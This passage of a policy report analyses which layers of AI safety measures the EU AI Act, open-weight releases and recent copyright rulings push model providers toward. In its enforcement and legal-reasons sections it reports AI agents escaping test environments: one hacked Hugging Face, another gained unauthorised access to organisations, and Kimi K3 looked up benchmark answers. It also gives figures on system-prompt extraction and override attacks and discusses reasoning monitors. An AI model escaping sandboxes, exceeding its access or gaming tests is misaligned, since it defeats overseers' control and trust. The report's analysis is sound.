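The measure also mentions less mature options, such as mathematical guarantees about a model's behaviour and ways for AI agents to identify themselves. Its example of data filtering is removing material that might cause undesirable behaviour in a model, such as written reasoning that misrepresents how an answer was reached. It does not mention removing dangerous knowledge, but does not rule it out.

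The duty therefore specifies who is responsible and what result they must achieve, but lets the company choose the layer. Unlike China's standard, Measure 5.1 sets no pass marks for particular layers. One company could comply mainly through filters and another mainly through its training data, as long as each could show that the remaining risk was acceptable.

How a company releases its model narrows its choice of safety measures. Filters and account bans might count as robust for a hosted model, but a company that publishes the weights would have to filter the training data, find fine-tuning that resists tampering, or delay the release. These technical limits would exist without any law, but the Code adds a commitment to take them into account before release.

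Offering tools to other firms is the most ambiguous example. A model provider might supply a classifier and leave its customers to install it. This looks like the downstream shift of work in Laufer and colleagues' model. But a classifier that many customers don't use would be hard to describe as robust, so the provider would presumably need to require its use or add its own protections.

### What the AI Office receives

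Before releasing a systemic-risk model, a company that has signed the Code of Practice must prepare a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must include the system prompt, the topics on which the company wants the model to refuse, and the principles it wants the model to follow. Companies must therefore disclose the system prompt even though Measure 5.1 does not list it. This requirement covers only the model provider's own prompt, so if a hospital's supplier adds an instruction never to discuss doses, the report does not have to include it.

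Prompts can change overnight, so the report can easily become outdated. Companies must update it when they have reason to believe that a change has seriously undermined their case that the model is safe enough. If they make such a change deliberately, they must update the report before releasing the change. For their most capable models, they must normally provide an updated report at least every six months. A small edit to the prompt would rarely require an update by itself, but one that made a model much more willing to help with cyberattacks might.

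The report must also describe every safety measure, its limitations, and how it satisfies Measure 5.1. Companies must compare the risk when their safeguards are working with the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. They must normally give some independent evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as one without trained refusals. A company can therefore cite a filter to argue that its service is safe enough, but will find it harder to hide what the model would do without the filter. China's 90 per cent test seems to serve a similar purpose, though its procedure is vaguer.

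Most of this information stays with the AI Office. The Code calls for published summaries only where necessary, so outsiders may not be able to tell which layer a company relied on.

### The open-source exemption

Some providers of freely available models do not have to prepare the technical file for the authorities or the information for downstream firms that Article 53 requires, and those outside the EU do not need to appoint a representative there. All these providers must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because releasing the weights reveals little about either.

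To qualify for the open-source exemption, a provider must do more than publish the model's weights. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use or requires very large companies to buy a separate licence. The provider cannot charge for access, or offer the model only on its own website alongside paid advertisements. It must also publish information about the model's architecture and use, including its capabilities and limitations. The licence may still restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and do not discriminate.

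The open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. A company that publishes the weights of such a model has the same duties to test it and reduce its risks as a company that keeps the weights private. Only the Code's commitment to protect the weights from theft ends on publication, because anyone can then download them. The company must still make its safeguards robust, which is harder once the weights are public.

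Below that level, a provider that qualifies has no general duty under these articles to make its model refuse anything. A company that puts the model into a high-risk product must make the product safe, perhaps with only the public documentation. Article 25 exempts suppliers of most open-source components from the written agreement, but expressly not suppliers of general-purpose models. It is unclear how a small company that downloaded a model anonymously would get the provider to sign such an agreement.

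The Act also exempts open-source AI systems, as distinct from models, unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to its transparency rules. Someone who removes the refusals from a downloaded model and shares the result for free could therefore avoid most of the Act's requirements. Other laws, including criminal law, may still apply.

### What has changed in documents and in models

The Code requires each company that signs to adopt a safety framework, a document that explains how the company will identify dangerous capabilities and which safeguards it will then apply. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind in 2024, so the Code cannot be the reason these companies created them.

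The Code may explain some of the content of developers' safety frameworks. In September 2025, two months after the Code appeared, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks in its framework. The Code requires every signatory to assess this risk. The timing suggests some influence, though the company had also been doing its own research on manipulation. Later revisions are harder to attribute to the Code because a California law has required large developers to publish similar frameworks since January 2026.

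Engineering changes are much harder to attribute to the Act. In May 2025, Anthropic put stronger filters on Claude Opus 4 to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It did so under its own voluntary policy, before the Code was final and before Article 55 applied. The Act had passed and drafts of the Code were circulating, so the company may have had them in mind, but its policy is enough to explain the filters. There is little public evidence that any provider has since moved a safeguard to a different layer because of Article 55.

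The AI Office is better placed to find such evidence. Companies that sign the Code must give the office their unredacted frameworks, with a record of how and why each version changed, and describe how safeguards differ between versions of a model. From a series of these reports, the office could tell whether a company began filtering its training data after the Code took effect, though not necessarily whether the Code was the reason.

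Differences between companies could also help. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the companies that signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter, not the chapters on transparency and copyright. PPC Land reported that Meta refused to sign. Because Meta must still comply with the Act, comparing its safeguards with those of signatories would measure the effect of the Code more than the effect of the legal duty behind it.

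A company that refuses to sign the Code has to explain how it complies by other means, for instance by comparing its measures with the Code's, and can expect more questions from the AI Office. The Commission may also reduce a company's fine because of its commitments under the Code. These incentives encourage companies to follow the same reporting process, but they do not favour placing safety measures at any particular layer.

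The law puts little pressure on providers to change the training data of older models. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Even then, the Commission does not expect them to retrain a model or make it unlearn material where this is impossible or the necessary information about the data is missing. They have to disclose and justify such cases in their copyright policy and training summary.

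### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not penalise a model provider for ignoring these duties. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order safety measures or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can be fined just for refusing to answer a request, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

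The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than thirty providers received them, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), published by the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes requests about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

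Some of the requests followed incidents over the summer, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. Its questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

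Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, partly because it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Code, however, commits companies to managing risks throughout a model's life, including during development. If the exclusion applies, the Commission may have less power over a dangerous test than over the resulting product.

European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September 2026 that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would do little about model weights that thousands of people have already copied.

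So far these powers have mainly produced questions and documents. The Commission can learn from an information request that a company relies on a weak filter, and could later order the company to do more. It would then have to decide whether to demand a particular measure or a safer result, and that decision would show more clearly whether the Act influences the choice of layer. The Commission may also be limited by its capacity. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

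### The delay for products and deployers

The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, the month the Commission gained its powers over model providers. A few days before the deadline, the EU postponed them through Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The regulation also banned systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

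The official reason for the delay was that technical standards and other support were not ready. National enforcement was also behind schedule. By March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point, although the deadline was August 2025.

For systemic risks, the EU therefore has something close to the provider-only rule in Laufer and colleagues' game-theoretic model. There, such a rule never reduces safety, though it achieves less than rules on both firms. When the downstream duties begin, the model provider will still have its own duty to reduce these risks, which should limit how much of the work it can leave to customers.

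For ordinary harms such as bad dosing advice, the developer of a high-risk medical product will have to make it safe once the high-risk rules apply, while the company that trained the underlying model may owe only documentation. This is closer to the downstream-only rule that can backfire, because a model provider might put less effort into medical refusals if it knew that European customers had to add their own safeguards. Lawsuits in the United States, bad publicity and the cost of maintaining a separate European model make that less likely.

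The postponement makes it possible to look for this effect. If models became more willing to give dosing advice around December 2027 or August 2028, while European medical products gained more filters, that would support the theory. The evidence would be stronger if providers changed only the versions for European business customers.

Rules for older systems may also influence where firms place safety measures. According to Mayer Brown, a high-risk system in service before its deadline generally comes under the new duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Replacing or retraining the model seems more likely to count as a significant change than editing the system prompt or adding a few words to a filter. A firm that wants to keep an old product outside the rules could therefore have a legal reason to prefer the smaller fix, even when retraining would make the product safer.

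## Open-weight releases

The EU's duties for the most capable models apply even when a company publishes the weights. A company that publishes them can meet those duties only through the training data and safety fine-tuning, because whoever runs the model controls the other safety layers.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes external safeguards on open-weight models, such as content filters, as trivially easy to disable. Safety fine-tuning is harder to remove, though often only slightly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, cites evidence that such training often suppresses abilities without removing them from the model.

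*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) also points out that a provider can no longer detect abuse of a model or trace it to a source once the weights are public. If the provider finds a fault, it can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. The largest models need so much computing power that few attackers could run or retrain them. But Tse and colleagues, who work for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model provider Z.ai, still think that a provider should apply stricter limits before it publishes weights, because it cannot tighten anything afterwards.

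### OpenAI's hosted and open-weight models

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and two days later it launched GPT-5 as a hosted model. According to a Future of Life Institute comparison of company policies, OpenAI guarded against biological and chemical misuse of GPT-5 in several ways. It trained the model to refuse or to give a safe partial answer, ran classifiers on live traffic, acted against the accounts of people who misused the model, and used identifiers to tell apart the users of its customers' apps.

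OpenAI could build safety measures for gpt-oss only into its training. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, particularly hazardous knowledge about biology, and then trained the models to refuse unsafe requests. Those refusals seem about as good as a hosted model's. In a set of difficult conversations about instructions for self-harm, the category closest to the question about a dangerous dose of a sedative, gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe output 91 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the hosted o4-mini and about 74 per cent for the older GPT-4o. The gpt-oss figure is for the model as released, before anyone modified it.

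For its open-weight release, OpenAI reused the data filter from GPT-4o, a hosted model from May 2024. Publishing the weights therefore doesn't explain why the filter exists, but it does make the filter more important because fewer other safeguards remain.

For the open release, OpenAI added a test of how dangerous someone else could make the model. It imagined an attacker with technical skill, a large budget and good training infrastructure, and made two altered versions of gpt-oss-120b, which it did not release. It trained both to comply with unsafe requests, then trained one further in biology and the other in hacking. The biology version could also search the web.

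Neither version reached "High" capability under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. However, every model in OpenAI's comparison beat the average human score on a test of virology problems, though all of them did worse than strong experts at finding mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures. None could complete any of five simulated network attacks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that these results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

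Outside experts reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered urgent. But it still set the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided what the results meant.

OpenAI also concluded that gpt-oss was unlikely to make open-weight models in general more dangerous, because on most of the biology tests at least one existing open model already came close to the altered gpt-oss. Two of the models that supported this conclusion, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out while the testing was under way. With this kind of comparison, each release makes the next one look less risky, even if the models as a group are becoming steadily more dangerous.

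### What OpenAI leaves to the deployer

A hospital might choose gpt-oss so that patients' records never leave its own servers. The hospital would get the model's trained refusals, but OpenAI warns that some organisations will need to add safeguards to match the protection around its hosted models. OpenAI calls the document it published with gpt-oss a model card instead of a system card because other people will build the systems that use the model.

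One of those safeguards concerns the model's written reasoning. OpenAI chose not to train gpt-oss to keep objectionable content out of its reasoning, because a model trained that way may learn to hide bad intentions. Deployers can then monitor the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. But the reasoning can contain material that breaks OpenAI's safety policies, so OpenAI tells developers to filter or summarise it before showing it to users.

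The system prompt is a weaker tool for this hospital than for OpenAI. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to put the instructions of whoever runs the model above those of the user, but gpt-oss does this less reliably than o4-mini. In tests where a user tried to extract the system prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept it secret 83 per cent of the time and o4-mini 99 per cent. When a user tried to override the instructions, gpt-oss-120b resisted 78 per cent of the time and o4-mini 92 per cent. OpenAI acknowledges that developers may therefore be less able to use the system prompt to stop misuse. It points out that they can fine-tune the model to resist attacks, but the hospital could do this only if it had the staff.

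### Llama, Kimi and other releases

Meta has gone further than OpenAI in supplying the missing filters. Since December 2023 it has offered Llama Guard, a separate model that labels a user's message or another model's answer as safe or unsafe. Later versions have categories for self-harm and for specialised advice, including medical advice, and the deployer can choose which to apply. A hospital could keep the self-harm category and drop the one for specialised advice. Meta says in its documentation that developers should not deploy Llama models without additional safeguards, but Llama Guard has to be installed separately, and a deployer can leave it out.

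Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 without the political filter it uses on its own API. It changed the training of the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it planned to publish the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version without these cuts.

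The cuts had a fairly small effect, removing about a sixth of the improvement since the older K3, which had solved 33.3 per cent. But they put the model behind DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, an open rival that scored 85.7 per cent on the same test and that the uncut version would have beaten. Like OpenAI, Moonshot seems to have judged the risk of its release against what people could already download.

Moonshot may not have filtered the pretraining data. Maier (2026) concludes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the new model probably retains anything K3 learned about hacking in pretraining, and the cut to its hacking ability may be easier to reverse than a pretraining filter would be.

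According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the makers of Beam, another open-weight model, did filter the pretraining data, but they removed sexual content and sensitive personal information and left filters aimed at individual harms for future models. They also trained a separate version of the model for safety, then taught the final model to imitate both that version and a more capable one.

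| Layer | OpenAI's hosted models | Open-weight releases |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | GPT-4o: filter for knowledge related to weapons | gpt-oss: the same filter. Llama 4: filtering, with few details. Beam: sexual content and personal information. Kimi K3.1 Pro: material on cyberattacks, probably in later training |
| Safety fine-tuning | GPT-5: refusals and safe partial answers | gpt-oss: refusals. Beam: imitation of a version trained for safety |
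| System prompt | OpenAI writes the prompt for ChatGPT | gpt-oss: training to put the deployer's instructions above the user's |
| Input and output filters | GPT-5: classifiers on live traffic | Llama: Llama Guard as a separate download. gpt-oss: advice to add safeguards |
| Access controls | GPT-5: action against accounts, identifiers for users of customers' apps | gpt-oss, Llama 4, Kimi K3 and Ergo: licence terms only |

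Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026, shows the commercial case for giving up the outer layers. Amazon (2026) explains that customers want to run a model on their own hardware and customise it with their own data. Moonshot had a different commercial reason. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Once the weights were public, other companies could run the model on their own computers.

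### Filtering the training data

The best evidence that a provider can build a lasting safeguard into the weights comes from *Deep Ignorance*. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. The aim was to keep the models ignorant of certain biology topics that are fairly harmless themselves but stand in for knowledge about biological weapons.

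The filter first searched every document for terms on a list. Documents with at least two of the terms went to a classifier, trained on examples labelled by experts, which decided whether to remove them. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the list flagged, which was 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main training set and 9.36 per cent of those in a smaller, higher-quality set used for the last stage of training. With the classifier, the filter removed 4.96 per cent of the smaller set.

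The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. They did much worse on the target topics, and no better than chance in one test format. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material by training them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this training far better than models with safeguards added after pretraining, which usually fail within a few hundred steps.

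Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text did not weaken the filter's effect either, so a hospital that fine-tuned a filtered model on its own documents would be unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident. The same kind of fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, the main alternative the researchers tested, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material.

A determined attacker might still succeed. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not very many, and that anyone able to run a hundred could probably run thousands more. They think finding good training material would be harder. The research dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

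Filtering also cannot stop a model from using information in its prompt. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods work better together, but no combination withstood an attack that used both extra training and supplied text. A model connected to a search engine can find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search engine, so the model may not add much danger. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss partly accounted for this problem by letting the altered biology model browse the web.

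A hosted provider could use the same weakness by filtering dangerous knowledge out of the model and then letting verified researchers connect the model to a restricted database. This arrangement works only while the provider controls access, because anyone can attach any database once the weights are public.

Filtering seems to suit some harms better than others. O'Brien and colleagues also examined models that another team had trained on data from which toxic and otherwise harmful text had been filtered. These models did not consistently resist tampering better than models trained on unfiltered data. Their explanation is that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small part of the training data, while a tendency to be abusive or comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on particular facts. If they are right, filtering could help keep a model from knowing how to make a weapon, but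 would do much less to make it refuse to help with fraud.

Labelling mistakes are a more practical problem. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an earlier filter that caught 98 per cent of the targeted material, but more than half of what it removed was harmless. The paper instead proposes steering dangerous knowledge into a chosen set of the model's parameters during training, so that the provider can remove it afterwards. This method tolerates labelling errors better than filtering does, because dangerous knowledge from unlabelled text can still end up in those parameters.

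It is unclear how well data filtering works on the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and Rathi and Radford's models were smaller still. Rathi and Radford write that most leading companies do some basic filtering for safety. But according to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most pretraining relies on simple rules that remove a small amount of text, such as pages from certain websites or explicit profanity. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the leading companies that mentioned filtering had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. The gpt-oss model card, for example, names the subject of the filter but does not compare the model with an unfiltered version.

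### Licences and use policies

A provider that cannot control how people use its model can still set conditions in the licence. OpenAI hosts GPT-5 and can close the account of someone who misuses it. Meta cannot switch off a downloaded copy of Llama, but it could sue for breach of the licence if it learned of the breach and could find the person responsible.

OpenAI attached very few conditions to gpt-oss. The Apache 2.0 licence lets people use, change and sell the model and disclaims most liability, and OpenAI asks users in a short usage policy to obey the law. The licence for Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, is much more restrictive. Its use policy bans several activities, including help with weapons, the promotion of self-harm and the unlicensed practice of medicine. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users also need separate permission from Meta, and that condition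 alone disqualifies Llama 4 from the EU's open-source exemption.

Suppose a website runs Llama 4 without filters and tells a user how much of a sedative would be fatal. Meta could argue that the website broke its terms and should bear the blame. The terms might help Meta in court, even though they did not prevent the answer. A judge could still ask whether Meta should have foreseen that some people would ignore the terms.

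According to its announcement in 华尔街见闻's *Kimi K3开放日*, Moonshot lets people use K3 freely for internal work and in end-user products, and refers them to its licence for anything else. *Amazon Ergo* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes Ergo's licence as more generous than its name suggests, but not open-source, because it attaches conditions to some uses.

Licence terms can also hinder safety research. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) criticises some major open-weight developers for not consistently offering legal protection to people who test their safeguards in good faith. Some developers also impede such testing with legal terms or technical obstacles. A restrictive licence might lead a university's lawyers to object to the research, but it is unlikely to deter a criminal who has a copy of the weights.

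Llama 4's use policy also withholds the licence from individuals who live in the EU and companies based there. Meta first imposed this restriction in 2024, on the Llama 3.2 models that could process images. It does not apply to people who use a product that contains the model, so an American company can offer Europeans an app built on Llama 4 that a French company would have no licence to build.

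This could shift legal responsibility as well as access, because a developer that brings a model to the EU despite a clear exclusion takes over the model provider's duties. Meta's exception for end users makes it doubtful that its exclusion of the EU is clear enough. If it is, those duties fall on the American app company; otherwise Meta keeps them, even though it will not license the model to European companies.

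### The hosted models that Anthropic withdrew

In June 2026 the US government relied on a control that providers of open-weight models lack, the ability to cut off access after release. On 12 June, Anthropic received an order under US export controls to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It announced the same day that it would "abruptly disable" them for everyone, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Fast Company Middle East explains that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time. A firm with better identity checks could have kept serving its American users.

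*Anthropic відключає моделі штучного інтелекту вищого рівня* (Сизов, 2026) reports that, as Anthropic understood it, US officials believed someone had found a way past the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from being used to find software flaws. Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that this should not be grounds for recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Two days earlier, it had called for the US government to have the power to block models that pose unacceptable risks. But *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it called this order disproportionate.

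Anthropic might have preferred to repair the weakness with new fine-tuning or a stronger filter. The order required it to restrict access instead, which is quicker and does not depend on a technical fix. The link between the legal demand and the safety measure is unusually clear, because Anthropic restricted access on the day of the order and cited the order as its reason. The withdrawal was temporary, which is also possible only with a hosted model.

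A few weeks later, Moonshot published K3's weights. If a government had found a similar weakness in K3 after that, it could have told Moonshot to close its API and asked websites to remove the files. Neither step would have affected the copies that people had already downloaded. An order before publication would have worked, but only if officials had known about the weakness by then.

### Legal and other reasons

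OpenAI seems to have tested gpt-oss without a law requiring it to. It attributes the testing to its own Preparedness Framework and what it calls long-standing views on open weights, not to a legal duty. The EU's duties for model providers had begun to apply three days before the release, but the strictest of them probably did not cover gpt-oss. According to the model card, training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At full speed in a common number format, that comes to about 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations, below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ for those duties.

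Moonshot's cuts to K3.1 Pro's hacking ability also have a more obvious explanation than the law. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) connects them with growing fears about attacks by autonomous AI. K3 had attracted scrutiny in August after it escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers, and the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned chips, so the company had reason to appear careful. It may also have had the EU's rules on systemic risk in mind, but its stated reason was that it did not want to extend what open models could do.

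In Laufer and colleagues' game, a provider that earns nothing from other firms' products needs an outside motive to invest in safety. For OpenAI and Moonshot, that motive seems most likely to be reputation.

The restriction on European users of Llama is the clearest case of a provider giving a legal reason. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would not release its next multimodal models in the EU because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Axios reported that Meta's difficulty was more with training on European users' data under data protection law than with the AI Act. The law led Meta to license the models to fewer users, but not to offer Europeans a safer version.

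Other companies have faced the same EU rules and disclosed much less. The Future of Life Institute compared companies' policies up to September 2025 and found no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. All three publish weights that people in Europe can download. They may have had private documents, and the European Commission could not yet impose fines. Still, if the law alone had been enough to make open-weight providers explain their safeguards, these companies should have produced something similar to what OpenAI published.

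Z.ai later helped write a risk framework for open-weight models, published in November 2026, three months after the Commission gained enforcement powers. The framework is voluntary guidance for developers in general. Tse and colleagues mention recommendations from China's standards committee TC260 and international scientific reports, so European enforcement is at most one of several possible influences.

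Amazon's hosted model Nova 2 provides a similar example. Amazon, which signed the EU's code of practice, has to publish summaries of its training content. Yet the AI Accountability Lab's *Amazon Nova 2* reports that researchers could not find a summary for the model, which Amazon released in December 2025, after the duty had begun. Amazon may have published one where they did not look. If it did not, even a simple disclosure duty had no visible effect on a large company that had promised to comply.

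The French company Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 model in October 2026. If Large 4 counts as having systemic risk, Mistral has to explain in its report to the AI Office why its safeguards should survive fine-tuning by third parties. If Mistral began filtering its pretraining data only after these duties applied, that would be better evidence of the law's effect than anything OpenAI or Moonshot has published.

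## Copyright rulings and the contracts that keep filters switched on

Copyright law may push a model provider to change its training data or its filters, depending on what a court counts as a copy. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the lyrics of a pop song that the model learned in training. If only the chatbot's answer is a copy, the provider can avoid infringement by filtering out the answer. If the model's weights are also a copy, the provider infringes by keeping the model on its servers, even if no user sees the lyrics. It would then have to change the training, buy a licence or move the servers abroad.

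### Munich and London

Courts in London and Munich reached opposite results on this question a week apart in November 2025. GEMA, the German collecting society for musical works, brought the Munich case over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that OpenAI's chatbot returned large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple requests. The court found that OpenAI had reproduced the lyrics both in the model and in its answers (Meese, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, 2025). HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI* adds that the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on any infrastructure in Germany.

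EU law has a copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, and AI companies rely on it for training. Meese reports that the Munich court applied the exception to preparing training data but not to training the model. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) interprets the judgment as also allowing training that does not lead to memorisation. Under that interpretation, a provider could comply by removing duplicates from its data, since a model is more likely to memorise a work that appears many times. Under either interpretation, an output filter would not help a provider comply with this part of the ruling.

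The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty argued that importing and distributing the model in the UK was secondary infringement, or dealing in an infringing copy made elsewhere. According to Adde (2026) in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court rejected this because the model's weights had never contained or stored copies of Getty's photographs. Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* quotes the judge's conclusion that exposing a model to infringing copies in training does not make the model an infringing copy.

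The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects* points out that Getty never argued that the model was, or included, a copy of its photographs, and argued instead that the statute did not require one. The London court therefore did not have to decide the legal consequences when a model has memorised a work and can be made to reproduce it, as in Munich.

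Getty had also complained about Stable Diffusion's outputs, but it dropped that claim during the trial, partly because Stability had blocked the prompts in question. The argument about the model's weights continued. Getty won a limited trade mark claim because its watermark appeared in some generated images. Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* notes that the court held the provider, not the users, liable for those images. According to the law firm CMS, the Munich court likewise rejected OpenAI's argument that users alone were responsible for what they generated.

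Both rulings could still change. IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* reports that the trial judge let Getty appeal on secondary infringement. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* gives November 2026 as the date of the Court of Appeal hearing. OpenAI's appeal was still pending at the end of July, according to the German music site laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026). Osler's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* predicts that an international consensus will take years.

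A win for Getty might affect where companies keep their models more than how they train them. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion enters the UK, while the web version runs on servers abroad and would presumably not infringe. Providers could then lawfully offer the model in the UK as a service but not distribute its weights there, which would give them a reason not to release the weights. Similarly, OpenAI could probably comply with the German order's ban on storage by moving its servers out of Germany, although it would still need to stop the lyrics appearing in answers to German users.

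### What a filter can and cannot fix

The same Munich chamber went further on 31 July 2026, in a case that GEMA brought against Suno, an American company whose model turns short text prompts into songs. According to the legal site Conventus Law, GEMA entered the lyrics, title and style of six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", but no information about the melody. The model produced the original melodies anyway, and the court concluded that they could only have come from the model itself.

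Suno replied that its model's parameters could not hold even 1 per cent of the training data. The court rejected this argument because GEMA had claimed only that the model contained these six works. The copy did not have to be exact either. The court compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards detail but still contains the song.

The court prohibited four separate acts, and a provider could avoid them at different layers.

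| Act the court prohibited | Where a provider could prevent it |
|---|---|
| Copying the songs for training, in the United States | Training data |
| Keeping the memorised songs in the model, in Germany | Training data, or servers outside Germany |
| Offering the model to the German public | Training data, and possibly filters |
| Producing recognisable versions of the songs | Training data, safety fine-tuning or filters |

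The third row is uncertain because the court reasoned that Suno's service held the memorised songs ready for retrieval through its interface. That reasoning would arguably not apply if a filter reliably blocked the songs, but the filter would need to be very reliable. GEMA had to repeat some prompts up to 176 times to get a match, and the court held that the songs would reach a public even if only one attempt in 176 succeeded.

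A filter could also protect a provider by leaving rightsholders with little evidence of what its model's weights contain. GEMA used the model's outputs to prove that the songs were in it, and a filter that catches every match would block such outputs. This protection disappears once the weights are public.

The ruling puts unusually direct pressure on training. The court held that the provider alone bears the risk of memorisation, and that if current technology cannot prevent it, the text and data mining exception does not cover training on protected works. The provider would then need licences, which would satisfy the law without any change to the model. Most of the harms that safety measures address cannot be resolved this way, since a licence would not make it safe, for example, to tell a patient how much of a sedative would be fatal.

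Suno can appeal, and the reasoning has critics. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* objects to the earlier OpenAI ruling's shift of liability to training. It would instead require providers to take reasonable precautions, such as removing duplicates, filtering, making models unlearn material and responding to complaints. The main responsibility would fall on users who deliberately extract protected text. That would let providers choose the layer at which to apply safeguards. It also seems to suit cases where a lyric appears only after determined effort better than cases where a user gets it just by asking.

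The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, may soon take its own position. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher complains that Google's Gemini chatbot reproduced its news articles. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, proposed that a chatbot's provider should be liable if infringement is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against infringement. His opinion does not bind the judges, according to the court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

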